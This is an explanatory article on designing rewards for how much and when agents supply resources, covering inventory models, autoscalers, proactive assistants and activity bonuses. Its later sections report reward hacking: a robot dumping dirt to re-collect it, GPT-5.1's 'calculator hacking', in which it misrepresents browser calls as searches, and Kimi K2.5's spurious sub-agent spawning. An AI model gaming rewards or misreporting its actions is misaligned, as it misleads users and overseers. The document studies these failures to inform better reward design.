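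In one version, daily customer demand followed a Poisson distribution, a standard model for random arrivals, with an average of 10 units. Covering demand with probability 0.9986 would take 21 units, but the reward also subtracts 1 for each unit above 20 on the retailer's shelves, so the best level is 20. The trained retailers held less, between 14.2 and 14.5 units on average. In a second version, demand averaged 2 units with a standard deviation of 1, and covering it with the same probability would take about 5 units. The trained retailers held more, between 5.5 and 9.

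These comparisons are rough, because stock fluctuates and its average is not the same as a target. But the costs alone don't easily explain why the agents held too little in one version and too much in the other, so imperfect learning probably played a part. *Collaborating in a competitive world* (Wang, Wang and Sobey, 2025) describes an earlier experiment with the same costs that supports this reading. When a single policy controlled both the factory and the retailer, it kept the retailer's stock at 18.91 units, almost exactly its capacity of 19. With separate policies, the retailer averaged 11.1 units, and the pair earned 1,891 per episode instead of 2,406. The single policy could also see both sets of stock, so not all of the difference in earnings comes from the stock level.

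The 2025 work also explains why the reward needs a penalty for excess. An agent penalised only for shortages can simply keep the store full. With no penalty for waste, the ratio is $s/(s+0) = 1$.

In both experiments, Wang and colleagues also tried penalising each agent for the other's shortages. In the 2026 version, the retailer received a penalty of 10 for each unit that the factory was short. The factory is short when the retailer orders more than the factory has, so the retailer can avoid this penalty by ordering less. The penalty therefore worked like a charge on large orders. With low demand, the retailer's average stock fell from 7.3 to 4.7 units, while its own shortages hardly changed.

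### Idle servers and slow responses

Cloud operators must also choose how much computing capacity to supply. An autoscaler is a program that starts and stops copies of an application as traffic rises and falls. If it runs too many copies, some sit idle, and if it runs too few, the application responds too slowly to meet the service target, which is the limit on response time that the operator has promised.

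Kumar, Verma and Buyya (2026), in *Stability-Aware Proactive Autoscaling Using a Double Deep Q-Network in Cloud Computing Environments*, give their agent the reward

$$r = 1.0 \times \text{CPU utilisation} \;-\; 2.0 \times \mathbf{1}\{\text{response time} > 4\text{ s}\}$$

Utilisation is the share of the allocated processing power in use. If four copies are running at 60% utilisation, starting a fifth would lower utilisation to 48% and reduce the reward by 0.12. The extra copy is worth starting if it lowers the chance of a slow response by more than 6 percentage points.

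This calculation treats utilisation as a number between 0 and 1. If the programmer entered it as a percentage, the fifth copy would lower the reward by 12 and the agent would never start it, because the penalty for a slow response is only 2. The units matter as much as the weights, but they are not entirely clear here. A table of example rewards in the same work lists values from 6.5 to 9.5, while the formula can't give more than 1 with utilisation as a fraction.

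The penalty also differs from a per-unit shortage cost because it is the same whether a response takes five seconds or fifty. Fixed penalties like this lead to less supply. If the depot paid a single fine of 4 on any day it ran short, instead of 4 for each missing seal, the best load would fall from 8 to 4. The effect can be worse for an overloaded server. If one more copy wouldn't bring the response time below four seconds, starting it brings no immediate gain, and an agent would start it only if it planned several steps ahead.

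In simulation, Kumar and colleagues' system broke the service target 11.8% of the time at 52.2% utilisation. A standard autoscaler, which adds a copy above 70% utilisation and removes one below 40%, broke it 19.7% of the time at 49.8%. The improvement can't all be credited to the reward, because the system also had a rule that moved only 60% of the way to the required number of copies at each step.

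*An Auto-scaling approach for serverless environments based on a multi-expert consensus mechanism* (Kashaniyan, Ashtiani and Ghassemi, 2026) uses a cost function with all the newsvendor's parts. It charges for every copy, adds a waste cost when use falls below the forecast and an overload cost when use exceeds it, and doubles the overload cost if the service target is missed. In the depot example, with a charge of 1 per seal, a waste cost of 1 and a shortage cost of 4, the ratio is 0.6 and the best load is 6. Doubling the shortage cost to 8 raises the ratio to 7/9, or about 0.78, and the best load to 8.

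Kashaniyan and colleagues use these costs to check proposed changes rather than to train an agent. Three forecasting models together propose adding or removing a copy, and the controller cancels the change if it would raise the estimated cost by more than a set margin. In their tests, this system cost about a third less to run than one based on fixed thresholds.

### Rewards that peak at a set point

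A designer can also keep the agent from supplying without limit by rewarding it for holding a quantity near a chosen level, the set point, and penalising it when the quantity rises above or falls below that level. Biologists call this kind of regulation homeostasis. For example, too much salt harms the body, and so does too little.

Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues (2021), in *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents*, build on a reward that Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin devised. The drive measures how far the body is from its set points. For quantities $x_i$ with set points $x_i^*$, it is

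$$\Delta(x) = \Big(\sum_i |x_i^* - x_i|^n\Big)^{1/m}$$

where the designer chooses $n$ and $m$. The reward for a step is the fall in drive, $\Delta(x_t) - \Delta(x_{t+1})$.

Suppose the oil tank has a set point of 10 litres and holds 4, and the drive is the square of the gap ($n$ = 2, $m$ = 1). The first litre delivered earns the agent 36 − 25 = 11. The sixth brings the tank to its set point and earns 1. The agent then loses 1 for the seventh litre and 3 for the eighth. The reward for each litre is therefore highest when the tank is furthest below its set point, and negative once the tank is above it.

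How far a bonus pushes the agent past the set point depends on the shape of the peak. With a bonus of 4 per litre and a squared drive, the agent stops 2 litres above the set point, because the next litre would reduce the reward by 5. If the drive is simply the gap in litres, each surplus litre reduces the reward by only 1, so the agent again supplies without limit. A peak that flattens out far from the set point, like a bell curve, has the same weakness.

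Paying for the fall in drive also removes the incentive to create needs in order to meet them, like the cleaning robot that makes more rubbish. Draining the tank loses exactly as much reward as refilling it earns. Without discounting, though, the total depends only on where the tank starts and ends, so an agent could leave it empty all week and fill it on Friday night for the same return. Discounting fixes this. Over an endless run, the return is

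$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t(\Delta_t - \Delta_{t+1}) = \Delta_0 - (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{t-1}\Delta_t$$

The agent can't change $\Delta_0$, so it maximises its reward by keeping the discounted total of future drives as small as possible, as Keramati and Gutkin proved. The factor $1-\gamma$ can make this incentive weak compared with other terms in the reward. At γ = 0.98, a day with a drive of 1 loses the agent only 0.02 in reward, which a modest penalty for van trips would easily outweigh. A designer who wants the tank full every day can avoid the problem by penalising the gap itself at each step.

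In Keramati and Gutkin's original model, the body does not change when the agent does nothing, so an agent that has reached its set point never has to act again. Laurencon and colleagues let the body use up its resources over time, and their simulated agent learned to keep replenishing them.

A reward with a symmetrical peak implies a critical ratio of 0.5, because it penalises a litre too many as much as a litre too few. With that ratio, the depot agent would send 5 seals and lose 7 a day at the true costs, compared with 4 for the best load. The depot's original reward also peaks where supply equals need, but it is four times as steep on the shortage side. A designer who cares more about shortage than waste should likewise make the shortage side steeper, or raise the set point.

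It also matters who chooses the utilisation target. Shaikh, Reali and Femminella (2026), in *Learning to Remember*, trained an autoscaler with a weighted sum of four terms: 0.55 for fast responses, 0.25 for processor use, 0.12 for successful requests and 0.08 for a steady number of copies. The processor term is highest when utilisation is within 10 percentage points of a target, and falls outside that range. But the agent picks the target from 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. Hitting a target of 30% earns as much reward as hitting 90%, so this term alone does not discourage idle capacity. The researchers designed the term this way to make the agent keep to its own targets.

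An agent could exploit this by keeping far more copies than it needs, but there is little sign that the trained agent did. On two real computer clusters, it responded about as fast as KEDA, a widely used autoscaler, while using 75% less capacity over time. Shaikh and colleagues also varied the four weights by 50% and found that their agent still scored higher than the alternatives. However, they only recalculated the scores of finished runs, so the test doesn't show how an agent trained with other weights would behave.

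A resource that regrows has a natural target for how much to take. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) had groups of language models share a fishing lake for twelve simulated months. The remaining fish double each month up to a fixed capacity, so a full lake recovers completely if the group takes no more than half. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 took less than half in the first month and kept the lake stocked for the whole year. GPT-4o-mini, Mistral-7B and all the Llama and Qwen models typically took more than 70% and emptied the lake within two months. Telling each model to consider what would happen if everyone harvested as it did made no difference for the Llama-2 models or Qwen-2.5-7B.

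### Language models as stock managers

Most tests of language models as stock managers use the newsvendor problem, because the right answer is known. In *Large Language Newsvendor*, each unit sells for 12 francs and costs either 3 or 9. A missed sale loses the profit and a leftover unit loses what it cost, so the critical ratio is (12 − 3)/12 = 0.75 or (12 − 9)/12 = 0.25. Demand is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 300, so the best orders are 225 and 75, as mentioned in the first section. Each model made 15 orders in a row, seeing the demand and profit after each one, and the researchers repeated this ten times.

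| | Average order, best is 225 | Average order, best is 75 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 182 | 175 |
| GPT-4o | 176 | 169 |
| LLaMA-8B | 148 | 158 |
| People, in a study from 2000 | 177 | 134 |

All of them stayed too close to 150, the average demand. LLaMA-8B even ordered more when the margin was low. The errors in the last column cost the most. An order of 75 earns about 114 francs a round on average, the typical human order of 134 earns about 46, and GPT-4's order of 175 loses about 84. In the other column, GPT-4's order still earns about 96% of the maximum. The errors persisted when the instructions included the formula for the best order, so the models didn't just lack the rule. The abstract calls GPT-4o near-optimal, but that fits only one of the three demand patterns, where the best orders, 165 and 135, were already close to the average.

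Zhao and colleagues measured the same pull towards the average in five models. Their anchoring factor is 0 for a model that orders the best quantity and 1 for a model that orders the average demand. In a high-margin problem, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite showed no anchoring, GPT-4.1 scored 0.405, and GPT-4o scored 1 and 0.925 under two wordings of the task. DeepSeek-V3 scored 1.375, so it ordered less than the average when it should have ordered more. If the average were 150 and the best order 225, GPT-4.1's score would mean an order of about 195 and DeepSeek-V3's an order of about 122. A prompt that encouraged slower, more careful thinking cut Qwen-2.5-72B's score from 0.7 to 0.255.

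All of these models are old by the standards of late 2026. gpt-5.6-sol wrote near-optimal ordering programs, which suggests that a recent model can overcome this bias if it can run code and knows the distribution of demand.

Zhao and colleagues also gave the five models a problem in which stock carried over between periods and deliveries took an unpredictable time.

| | Average cost per period | Average stock, in periods of demand | Share of periods with a shortage |
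|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 332 | 2.4 | 25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 542 | 4.1 | 29% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 649 | 6.8 | 26% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 794 | 1.7 | 54% |
| GPT-4o | 1,090 | 4.6 | 46% |

DeepSeek-V3 made the error that the newsvendor rule describes, holding little stock and often running out. The rule does not explain Qwen-2.5-72B, which held nearly three times as much stock as GPT-4.1 and ran out just as often. GPT-4o held almost twice as much as GPT-4.1 and ran out nearly twice as often. Both Qwen-2.5-72B and GPT-4o must have held much of their stock when there was no demand for it.

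## Supplying at the right time

Holding stock when nobody needs it is a mistake of timing as well as quantity. A designer who cares when supplies arrive can discount later rewards, set a deadline, or penalize late or early arrival.

### Early, late and never

Suppose the depot has a part worth 100 to the workshop, and the mechanics will be ready for it in ten hours. The table shows the reward for delivering it at different times.

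| Delivered after | Discount factor of 0.99 per hour | Charge of 2 per hour late | Hard deadline at 10 hours | Charges of 2 per hour late and 1 per hour early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 hours | 100 | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| 10 hours | 90 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 20 hours | 82 | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| 30 hours | 74 | 60 | 0 | 60 |

With a discount factor of 0.99 per hour, a ten-hour delay loses about 10% of the value. Discounting sets no due time, so the agent hurries from the start, even though the mechanics can't use the part yet. Giving the reward when they fit the part, instead of when the van arrives, removes this rush. The loss is also proportional to the part's value, so an hour's delay loses 1 on a part worth 100 but only 0.05 on a part worth 5. Raising the loss on the part worth 5 to 1 would take a discount factor of 0.8. A reward 20 hours away would then keep about 1% of its value, so the agent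 would give little weight to the next day when planning.

A hard deadline gives the agent no reason to deliver once it has passed. Suppose a van trip costs 30 and the part is already two hours late. The trip would now earn nothing, so the agent cancels it while the machine stands idle. If the agent is instead charged 2 for each hour of lateness, the trip is worthwhile when the part would otherwise be missing for more than 15 further hours, even without the reward of 100 for delivering on time.

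The two terms also lead the agent to do jobs in a different order. Suppose two repairs take two hours each, and one is already late while the other is due in three hours. With the hourly charge, the agent should do the late repair first, which adds three hours of lateness in total instead of four. With the deadline, it should first do the repair that can still be finished on time, and then it has no reason to do the late one.

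The program has to subtract the lateness penalty hour by hour while the part is late. If it instead subtracts the whole penalty at delivery, a part more than 50 hours late earns a negative reward, and the agent does better by never delivering it.

Many real delays fall between these cases. *Attention-Sensitive Alerting* (Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel, 1999) discusses an email about a meeting. Each hour it goes unread leaves less time to prepare, but once the meeting is over, further delay usually does less harm because many of the options are gone. A designer could use a high hourly penalty before the meeting and a low one afterwards.

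A penalty for being early makes the agent aim for the due time. If the journey time is uncertain, the newsvendor rule applies to minutes instead of seals. Suppose the drive is equally likely to take any time from 20 to 60 minutes, and the penalty is 4 for each minute late and 1 for each minute early. The agent should allow 52 minutes, which gives it a probability of 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8 of arriving on time.

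### Deliveries that take days

Now suppose that the depot itself has to order oil, and that each order takes $L$ days to arrive. By the time today's order arrives, every earlier order will have arrived too, and nothing ordered later can have. If customers wait for any oil the depot can't supply at once, the stock at the end of that day is

$$I_{t+L} = P_t - (D_t + D_{t+1} + \dots + D_{t+L})$$

Here $P_t$ is the oil in the tank plus all the oil on order, including today's order, minus any oil the depot owes, and each $D$ is one day's demand. *Non-Stationary Inventory Control with Lead Times* (2026) uses the same identity. The agent can therefore still use the newsvendor rule, but it has to compare $P_t$ with demand over $L+1$ days.

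Suppose daily demand is normally distributed with a mean of 10 litres and a standard deviation of 3, and is independent from day to day. Each missing litre carries a penalty of 9 per day.

| Delivery delay | Average demand to cover | Best $P_t$ at a holding cost of 1 | Best $P_t$ at a holding cost of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 13.8 | 14.9 |
| 3 days | 40 | 47.7 | 49.7 |
| 8 days | 90 | 101.5 | 104.6 |

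A longer delay raises the target because each extra day requires 10 more litres on order and a larger reserve above average demand, as demand has more time to differ from the forecast. The reserve grows with the square root of the number of days covered, from 3.8 litres with no delay to 11.5 with a delay of eight days. Halving the holding cost raises the reserve by about a quarter at every delay. A designer who finds the tank too full should therefore check the delivery times before raising the holding cost.

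An agent that looks only at its tank will order too much. If it is 10 litres short and deliveries take three days, it orders 10 litres each day until the first delivery arrives, for a total of 30 litres to fill a gap of 10. This may partly explain why GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5-72B held so much stock in the test with delivery delays. To avoid the problem, *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research* (2025) includes current stock and a list of incoming orders in the agent's state.

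The delay also affects which costs should count towards the agent's score. *VC Theory for Inventory Policies* (2024) excludes costs from the first $L$ days, which the agent can't influence, and keeps counting until $L$ days after the last order. If the score stopped at the last order, the agent could skip its final orders without being penalised for the resulting shortages.

Maggiar and colleagues credit Samuel Karlin and Herbert Scarf with showing, in 1958, that ordering up to a fixed target is optimal when customers wait. If customers go elsewhere, the identity above no longer holds, because demand that arrives while the tank is empty doesn't use up later deliveries. According to *Reinforcement Learning in MDPs with Information-Ordered Policies* (2025), a fixed target is then optimal only if there is no delay or as the cost of a lost sale grows without limit. *Deep Inventory Management*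 (2022) reports from earlier research that ordering the same amount every day tends to work better when delays are long. Today's stock is then a poor guide to what the tank will hold weeks later, so reacting to it helps less.

### Deciding whether to help

An assistant that watches someone work has a simpler choice of quantity, since it either offers help or stays silent. Let $p$ be the probability that the person needs help, $f$ the cost of a false alarm and $m$ the cost of a miss. Offering help costs $(1-p)f$ on average, and staying silent costs $pm$. The assistant should step in when the first is smaller, that is, when

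$$p > \frac{f}{f+m}$$

If the penalty is 1 for a false alarm and 4 for a miss, the agent should supply an item when the probability that it will be needed is above 0.2. This is the newsvendor problem for a van that can carry only one seal, where a false alarm corresponds to waste and a miss to a shortage.

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) derived a more general form of the threshold. It gave a separate value to each of the four outcomes (help or silence, needed or not), whereas the formula above gives both correct decisions a value of zero. Horvitz's test system, LookOut, read a person's email and estimated the probability that they wanted to schedule something. The threshold rises when the person is concentrating, because an unwanted interruption does more harm then, and falls when they are in a hurry and missing out on help would be worse.

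LookOut could also ask first. Suppose a question costs 0.2 if the person doesn't need help and 0.5 if they do, because it delays the help. With the other costs at 1 and 4, the assistant should stay silent when the probability that the person needs help is below about 0.05, ask when it is between that and about 0.62, and act without asking above that. Being able to ask lowers the probability at which the assistant first speaks up and raises the probability at which it acts without asking.

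These calculations compare offering help now with never offering it, but an assistant can usually wait. People using LookOut spent more time reading longer messages before they wanted the calendar, so the system waited longer to offer it for those messages. An alert system by Horvitz and colleagues calculates the cost of waiting by multiplying the expected loss per minute by the time until the person would check their email anyway. If delaying a message loses 0.6 a minute on average and the person will look in 20 minutes, an immediate alert saves 12, which justifies an interruption that costs 5. If they will look in five minutes, it saves only 3 and the system should wait. One alert can also cover several messages so that the interruption cost is incurred only once, just as a fixed charge per trip favours larger loads.

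A model that chooses between acting and waiting needs an estimate of what happens if it waits. In *See, Foresee, Act*, Zhang, Min and colleagues (2026) trained a shop-assistant model to watch a short video of a customer, predict the result of five options, including leaving the customer alone, and choose one. On 509 mostly synthetic examples, it made the preferred choice 63.65% of the time. When the researchers withheld only the prediction for leaving the customer alone, accuracy fell to 47.94%, although the model could still choose that option. GPT-4o, a general model without this training, reached 68.96% on the same examples.

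### PRISM's two estimates

A person may need help and still not want the help on offer. Fu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, therefore had their assistant estimate two probabilities, that the person needs help ($p_n$) and that they would accept an offer ($p_a$). It steps in when

$$p_a \ge \frac{f}{f + p_n m}$$

With costs of 1 and 4, the threshold is 0.2 if the need is certain, 0.33 if its probability is 0.5, and 0.71 if its probability is 0.1. The less likely the need is, the more confident the assistant has to be that the person will accept.

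The formula assumes that an offer costs nothing if the person accepts it, even if they didn't need it. Suppose the probability of need is 0.1 and that of acceptance is 0.8. The assistant steps in, because 0.8 is above 0.71. But the test that Fu and colleagues used counts an offer as correct only if the person both needed and accepted it. If the two are independent, the probability of that is only 0.08, well below the threshold of 0.2 for a single probability. (A reward for accepted help can also lead an agent to create the need it then meets.)

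The assistant first makes a quick estimate of acceptance. If the estimate is within 0.1 of the threshold, it makes a second one with more reasoning. This saves effort on clear cases, where more thought is unlikely to change the decision.

Fu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-8B, on selected decisions by a larger model, DeepSeek-R1. They tested it on 233 recorded clips of people coding, writing or going about daily life. Three language models voted on whether each offer was welcome, and they agreed with a panel of human volunteers 89% of the time.

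| | Needs met with an offer (recall) | Offers that were false alarms | Events with an offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.1% | 51.9% | 95% |
| Qwen3-8B before training | 73.8% | 26.7% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 98.1% | 27.6% | 93% |
| PRISM | 98.9% | 22.9% | 99% |

The false-alarm figure is the share of offers that were unwelcome, not the share of quiet moments the assistant interrupted. The last column follows from the published recall, precision and accuracy, assuming these have their usual meanings. It suggests that PRISM made an offer at almost every event. If so, its advantage over GPT-4o came almost entirely from making more welcome offers, rather than from holding back. Human experts rated PRISM slightly lower than the language models did, with 25.9% false alarms, but still ahead of DeepSeek-R1 at 29.7%.

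The benefit of a second, slower look at cases near the threshold is uncertain because two sets of results disagree. In the first, with a miss penalised twice as heavily as a false alarm, quick estimates alone gave 28.9% false alarms, slow reasoning on every case gave 24.8%, and slow reasoning only near the threshold gave 21.2%. In the second, at the same penalty ratio, the selective version gave 26.9%, which would cut its gain over quick estimates from about 8 percentage points to 2. The selective version took 196 milliseconds or less in 95% of cases, compared with 312 for slow reasoning on every case.

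It is also unclear which threshold the experiments used. An appendix gives $p_n m/(f + p_n m)$ as the one in the code and links all the results to it. This version would be stricter when the need is greater, when it should be less strict. The results fit the first formula better. When Fu and colleagues raised the cost of a false alarm from 0.25 to 1.2 times the cost of a miss, recall fell from 100% to about 90%. The appendix's version would have made the assistant act more readily.

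### Badly calibrated probabilities

A threshold of 0.2 works only if the agent's probabilities are calibrated, meaning that people really do need help in about 20% of the cases where the agent estimates 0.2. Calibration matters most near the threshold, where a small error can change the agent's decision. Suppose the true probability is 0.1 and the agent estimates 0.3. It steps in and receives an average penalty of 0.9, when the average penalty for staying silent would have been 0.4. If the true probability is 0.6 and the agent estimates 0.9, the error adds no penalty, because the agent would step in at either value.

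A more complex rule can do worse than a simple one if its inputs are poor. Fu and colleagues found that in Qwen3-8B before training, a fixed threshold of 0.5 gave 92% recall and 28% false alarms. The threshold that adapts to need gave 72% recall and 32% false alarms, because it added the errors in the need estimate to those in the acceptance estimate.

After training, the researchers corrected the estimates of need and acceptance with temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds of each probability by a constant. The constant for need was 0.5, which turns an estimate of 0.7 into 0.84, so the original estimates had been too close to 50%. The average gap between estimated and actual frequencies fell from 21.5 to 12.2 percentage points for need and from 13.2 to 7.4 for acceptance. Decisions improved less, with false alarms falling from 25.2% to 22.9% in one comparison and from 26.0% to 25.1%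 in another. Large errors in the estimates affected decisions much more. When the researchers deliberately distorted the estimates, false alarms rose to 47% in one extreme case and recall fell to 37% in the other.

Training can also build a cost ratio into the estimates without anyone choosing it. In *Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to decide when to call a language model for help, with a fixed threshold of 0.5. Most of their training examples called for help, so they gave these less weight. If, for illustration, each one counted a quarter as much as an example that called for silence, a perfectly trained model would output 0.5 when the true probability was 0.8. The effective threshold would then be 0.8, as if a false alarm were four times as bad as a miss. The small model still raised the average F1 score, which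 combines precision and recall, by 3.2 points across 14 language models, compared with calling the language model at every event.

### Rewards and benchmarks for timing

*ProActor* (Ding, He and colleagues, 2026) trained an assistant that follows customer-service and mortgage conversations and prepares software actions. For each action, another language model marked a window of turns in which it would be useful. One version of the reward adds 0.05 times the share of proposed actions whose window has not yet closed, and subtracts 0.01 times the share of triggered actions that fall outside the reference set. The timing bonus does not penalise early actions, so an action proposed 20 turns too soon adds as much to it as one proposed just in time.

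Another version changes the weights during training. The first third of training has a timing bonus and no penalty for faulty triggers, which encourages the assistant to try acting early. The last third drops the bonus and gives the penalty a weight of 0.4.

*PASK* (Xie, Hu and colleagues, 2026) defines the objective of a helpful assistant as a discounted sum of the value of its help minus λ times the cost of interruption. The paper's benchmark contains 3,936 turns from 100 real conversations, and people marked 41.9% of the turns as calling for help. The benchmark uses a simpler measure than the objective, balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on those turns and the accuracy on the rest, so a model that never speaks scores 50%.

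Because turns that call for help are less common, each miss lowers balanced accuracy about 1.4 times as much as a false alarm. The best threshold for this benchmark is therefore 0.419, the share of turns that call for help. A designer who considers a miss four times as bad as a false alarm would want an assistant that offers help more readily than the one with the highest score.

In *HALO*, Pei, Wang and colleagues (2026) placed ten models in simulated personal environments with email, calendars and files, and stopped each scenario at several points to see what the model would do. HALO-Arena relies on verdicts from twenty annotators, who accepted or rejected 8,000 responses. They accepted silence when the model was right not to intervene, and when they rejected an intervention, they recorded whether it was too early, too late, too little or too much.

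| | PASK's benchmark | HALO-Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Correct silence | Counts as correct on a turn without a need | Acceptable |
| Wrong silence | Miss | Rejected as inaction |
| Help before the need arises | False alarm | Rejected as premature |
| Cost of a miss relative to a false alarm | About 1.4 | 1 |

Models showed opposite faults on the two benchmarks. Seven of the nine general-purpose models that Xie and colleagues tested did much worse on turns where help was needed than on turns where it wasn't. Claude Haiku 4.5 was right on 93.4% of the turns that didn't need help but only 38.9% of those that did. The model the researchers trained was more balanced, at 83.1% and 85.2%. In HALO-Arena, 61.2% of the rejected responses came too early or went too far, and premature help was almost three times as common as late help.

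Different models and tasks could explain much of this difference. Most of the models in HALO-Arena are newer, and its scenarios deliberately include points where help would be premature. It also lets models act as well as speak, for example by sending a message or making a payment, which gives them more ways to overstep.

Intervening more often did not reliably make the models more acceptable. Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened 29 percentage points more often than Gemini 3.8 Flash at 623 points where both models had a verdict. It gained 6 percentage points from accepted interventions but lost 21 from cases where the annotators had accepted silence. The annotators never rejected Qwen3.8-27B for inaction, but it stayed silent in only 0.38% of its responses, and they accepted 55% of its responses overall. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest acceptance rate of the ten models, at 73%, and stayed silent in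 30% of its responses.

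## Bonuses for using resources

If an assistant stays silent too often or ignores its tools, its designer can add a bonus for each offer of help or each tool call. Counting calls is much easier than judging whether they were useful. But the bonus rewards activity rather than results, so the agent has a reason to act when no action is needed, or to create the need itself.

### The vacuum cleaner

The standard example is the cleaning robot from the first section. In Russell and Norvig's textbook, it is a vacuum cleaner that dumps its dirt on the floor and collects it again.

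Suppose the robot earns $b$ for each unit it collects. Tipping a unit out costs $c$ in electricity, and picking it up one step later costs $e$. On a clean floor, doing nothing earns zero, so creating a need and then meeting it is better whenever

$$-c + \gamma(b - e) > 0 \quad\text{or}\quad b > e + \frac{c}{\gamma}$$

With both costs at 0.1 and γ = 0.9, any bonus above about 0.21 makes the robot dump dirt. If the bonus is 1, the designer could stop this with a penalty of at least 0.71 per step for each unit of dirt on the floor.

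The loop also displaces real work. Suppose the robot gets a bonus of 1 for each unit of dirt it collects and a penalty of 0.1 for each action, without discounting. It can tip out ten units in one action but collects only one at a time. A full cycle then takes 11 actions and earns 10 − 1.1 = 8.9, or about 0.81 per action. If the next room is three moves away and contains $n$ units of real dirt, cleaning it takes $n + 3$ actions and earns $n - 0.1(n+3)$. This earns more per action than the loop only if $n$ is more than 30, so the robot ignores a room with 20 units of dirt and keeps tipping out and collecting its own.

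The robot earns 0.9 per action for cleaning real dirt right beside it, more than it earns from the loop. A designer who tests the robot in a dirty room will therefore see it clean properly, and the fault will appear only once the room is clean.

The textbook's remedy is to reward a clean floor at each step instead of the act of cleaning. Dumping dirt then loses reward. (A simulated bicycle that earned reward for riding towards its goal learned to ride in circles for much the same reason, and a theorem about potential functions shows how to prevent such loops.)

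When the depot's bonus for sending seals was higher than the waste cost, nothing limited the load. The agent could collect the bonus without creating a need for seals. A bonus for tool calls works the same way, since a language model can make a call at any time.

### Calculator hacking

OpenAI found that GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, used its browser tool as a calculator while presenting the action as a search. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) calls this behaviour calculator hacking. In a December 2025 blog post, OpenAI researchers traced it to a training bug that rewarded superficial use of web tools.

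Making a call to do a sum is an easy way to earn such a reward. The model can often work out the answer anyway, and the call can't return a misleading web page. Checking the final answer wouldn't expose the behaviour, because the answer may well be right even though the user is misled about where it came from. The bug explains the pointless calls better than the pretence of searching, though perhaps a call had to look like a search to earn the reward.

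Even a tiny bonus can have this effect under some training methods. Suppose GRPO compares four correct answers, and two of them include a pointless call that earns 0.01. The rewards are 1.01, 1.01, 1 and 1. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the scores are +1, +1, −1 and −1, the same as if the answers without a call had been wrong. A bonus of 0.5 would give the same scores. OpenAI has not made public whether its training worked this way.

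OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that GPT-5.1 Thinking was deceptive in 7.7% of production traffic, compared with 1.6% for its successor, GPT-5.2 Thinking. OpenAI counted a response as deceptive if it misrepresented the model's reasoning or actions, and measured the rate with monitors that read the models' reasoning in large samples of traffic from tests before release. The 7.7% covers every kind of deception, including invented facts and citations, so calculator hacking accounts for only part of it. Calculator hacking was still the most frequent misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's later comparison of releases from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, and the only new kind the company found in ChatGPT traffic over that period.

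OpenAI also tested whether it could have found the problem before release. Its researchers took real conversations with the previous model, removed the last response and had GPT-5.1 write a new one. An automated audit then searched the new responses for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues report in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that this audit would have caught calculator hacking. But they ran it after the fact, and the behaviour was fairly common, so the result is weak evidence that the audit would catch rarer faults.

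Williams and colleagues still found calculator hacking after GPT-5.1, at 11.0 cases per 100,000 responses in GPT-5.2 and 35.2 in GPT-5.4. Their simulation had predicted 1.7 for GPT-5.4, the largest error among the 20 behaviours they tracked. They attribute most of the error to differences between the simulated and real environments, which makes sense because the behaviour depends on a working browser.

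### Rewarding Kimi K2.5 for delegating

The faulty reward in GPT-5.1 was an accident, but some developers add activity bonuses on purpose. Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, can act as an orchestrator, which splits a task into parts and starts sub-agents to work on them at the same time. The Kimi Team (2026), in *Kimi K2.5*, trained the orchestrator with the reward

$$r = \lambda_1 r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2 r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}}$$

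The task term, $r_{\text{perf}}$, measures the success and quality of the final result. Training did not change the sub-agents, which were copies of earlier models, because a correct final answer doesn't show that every sub-agent did its part well.

The parallel bonus, $r_{\text{parallel}}$, rewards the orchestrator for starting sub-agents. It addresses what the Kimi Team call serial collapse, in which the orchestrator settles into doing everything alone. Suppose an untrained orchestrator completes 60% of large searches when it works alone but only 40% when it delegates, because it divides the work badly. With practice, delegating would succeed 80% of the time. Under the task term alone, training favours working alone, so the orchestrator rarely gets that practice. A bonus of 0.3 for delegating raises its expected reward early in training from 0.4 to 0.7, above the 0.6 for working alone.

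An orchestrator can earn that bonus by starting many sub-agents with nothing useful to do, which the Kimi Team call spurious parallelism. The finish bonus, $r_{\text{finish}}$, therefore rewards sub-tasks that the sub-agents complete. This discourages impossible or meaningless assignments, but an orchestrator could still collect both bonuses by assigning sub-tasks that are easy to finish but unnecessary, such as asking ten sub-agents for the capital of France.

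For this reason, the weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ fall to zero during training, so only the task term remains at the end. By then, the orchestrator in the example succeeds 80% of the time by delegating, so it has no incentive to go back to working alone.

When the bonus shrinks during training, the schedule affects how long the orchestrator has to learn which tasks don't benefit from delegation. Suppose it answers 90% of simple questions correctly alone and 85% with sub-agents, and a correct answer earns a reward of 1. With a bonus of 0.3 for delegating, it earns more by delegating these questions too. If the bonus falls to zero at a steady rate, this remains true until the bonus drops below 0.05, five sixths of the way through the schedule. The orchestrator then has only the last sixth, plus any later training, to learn to answer these questions alone. The Kimi Team give neither the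 starting weights nor the schedule, so outsiders can't check how much time K2.5 had.

The effect of shrinking a bonus also depends on the training algorithm. Kimi's algorithm subtracts the group's average reward but does not divide by the standard deviation, so the effect shrinks with the bonus. GRPO does divide by the standard deviation, so a bonus of 0.001 could still favour some equally good answers over others as strongly as a bonus of 0.3. The effect would end only when the bonus reached zero or became too small for the software to register.

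### Counting critical steps

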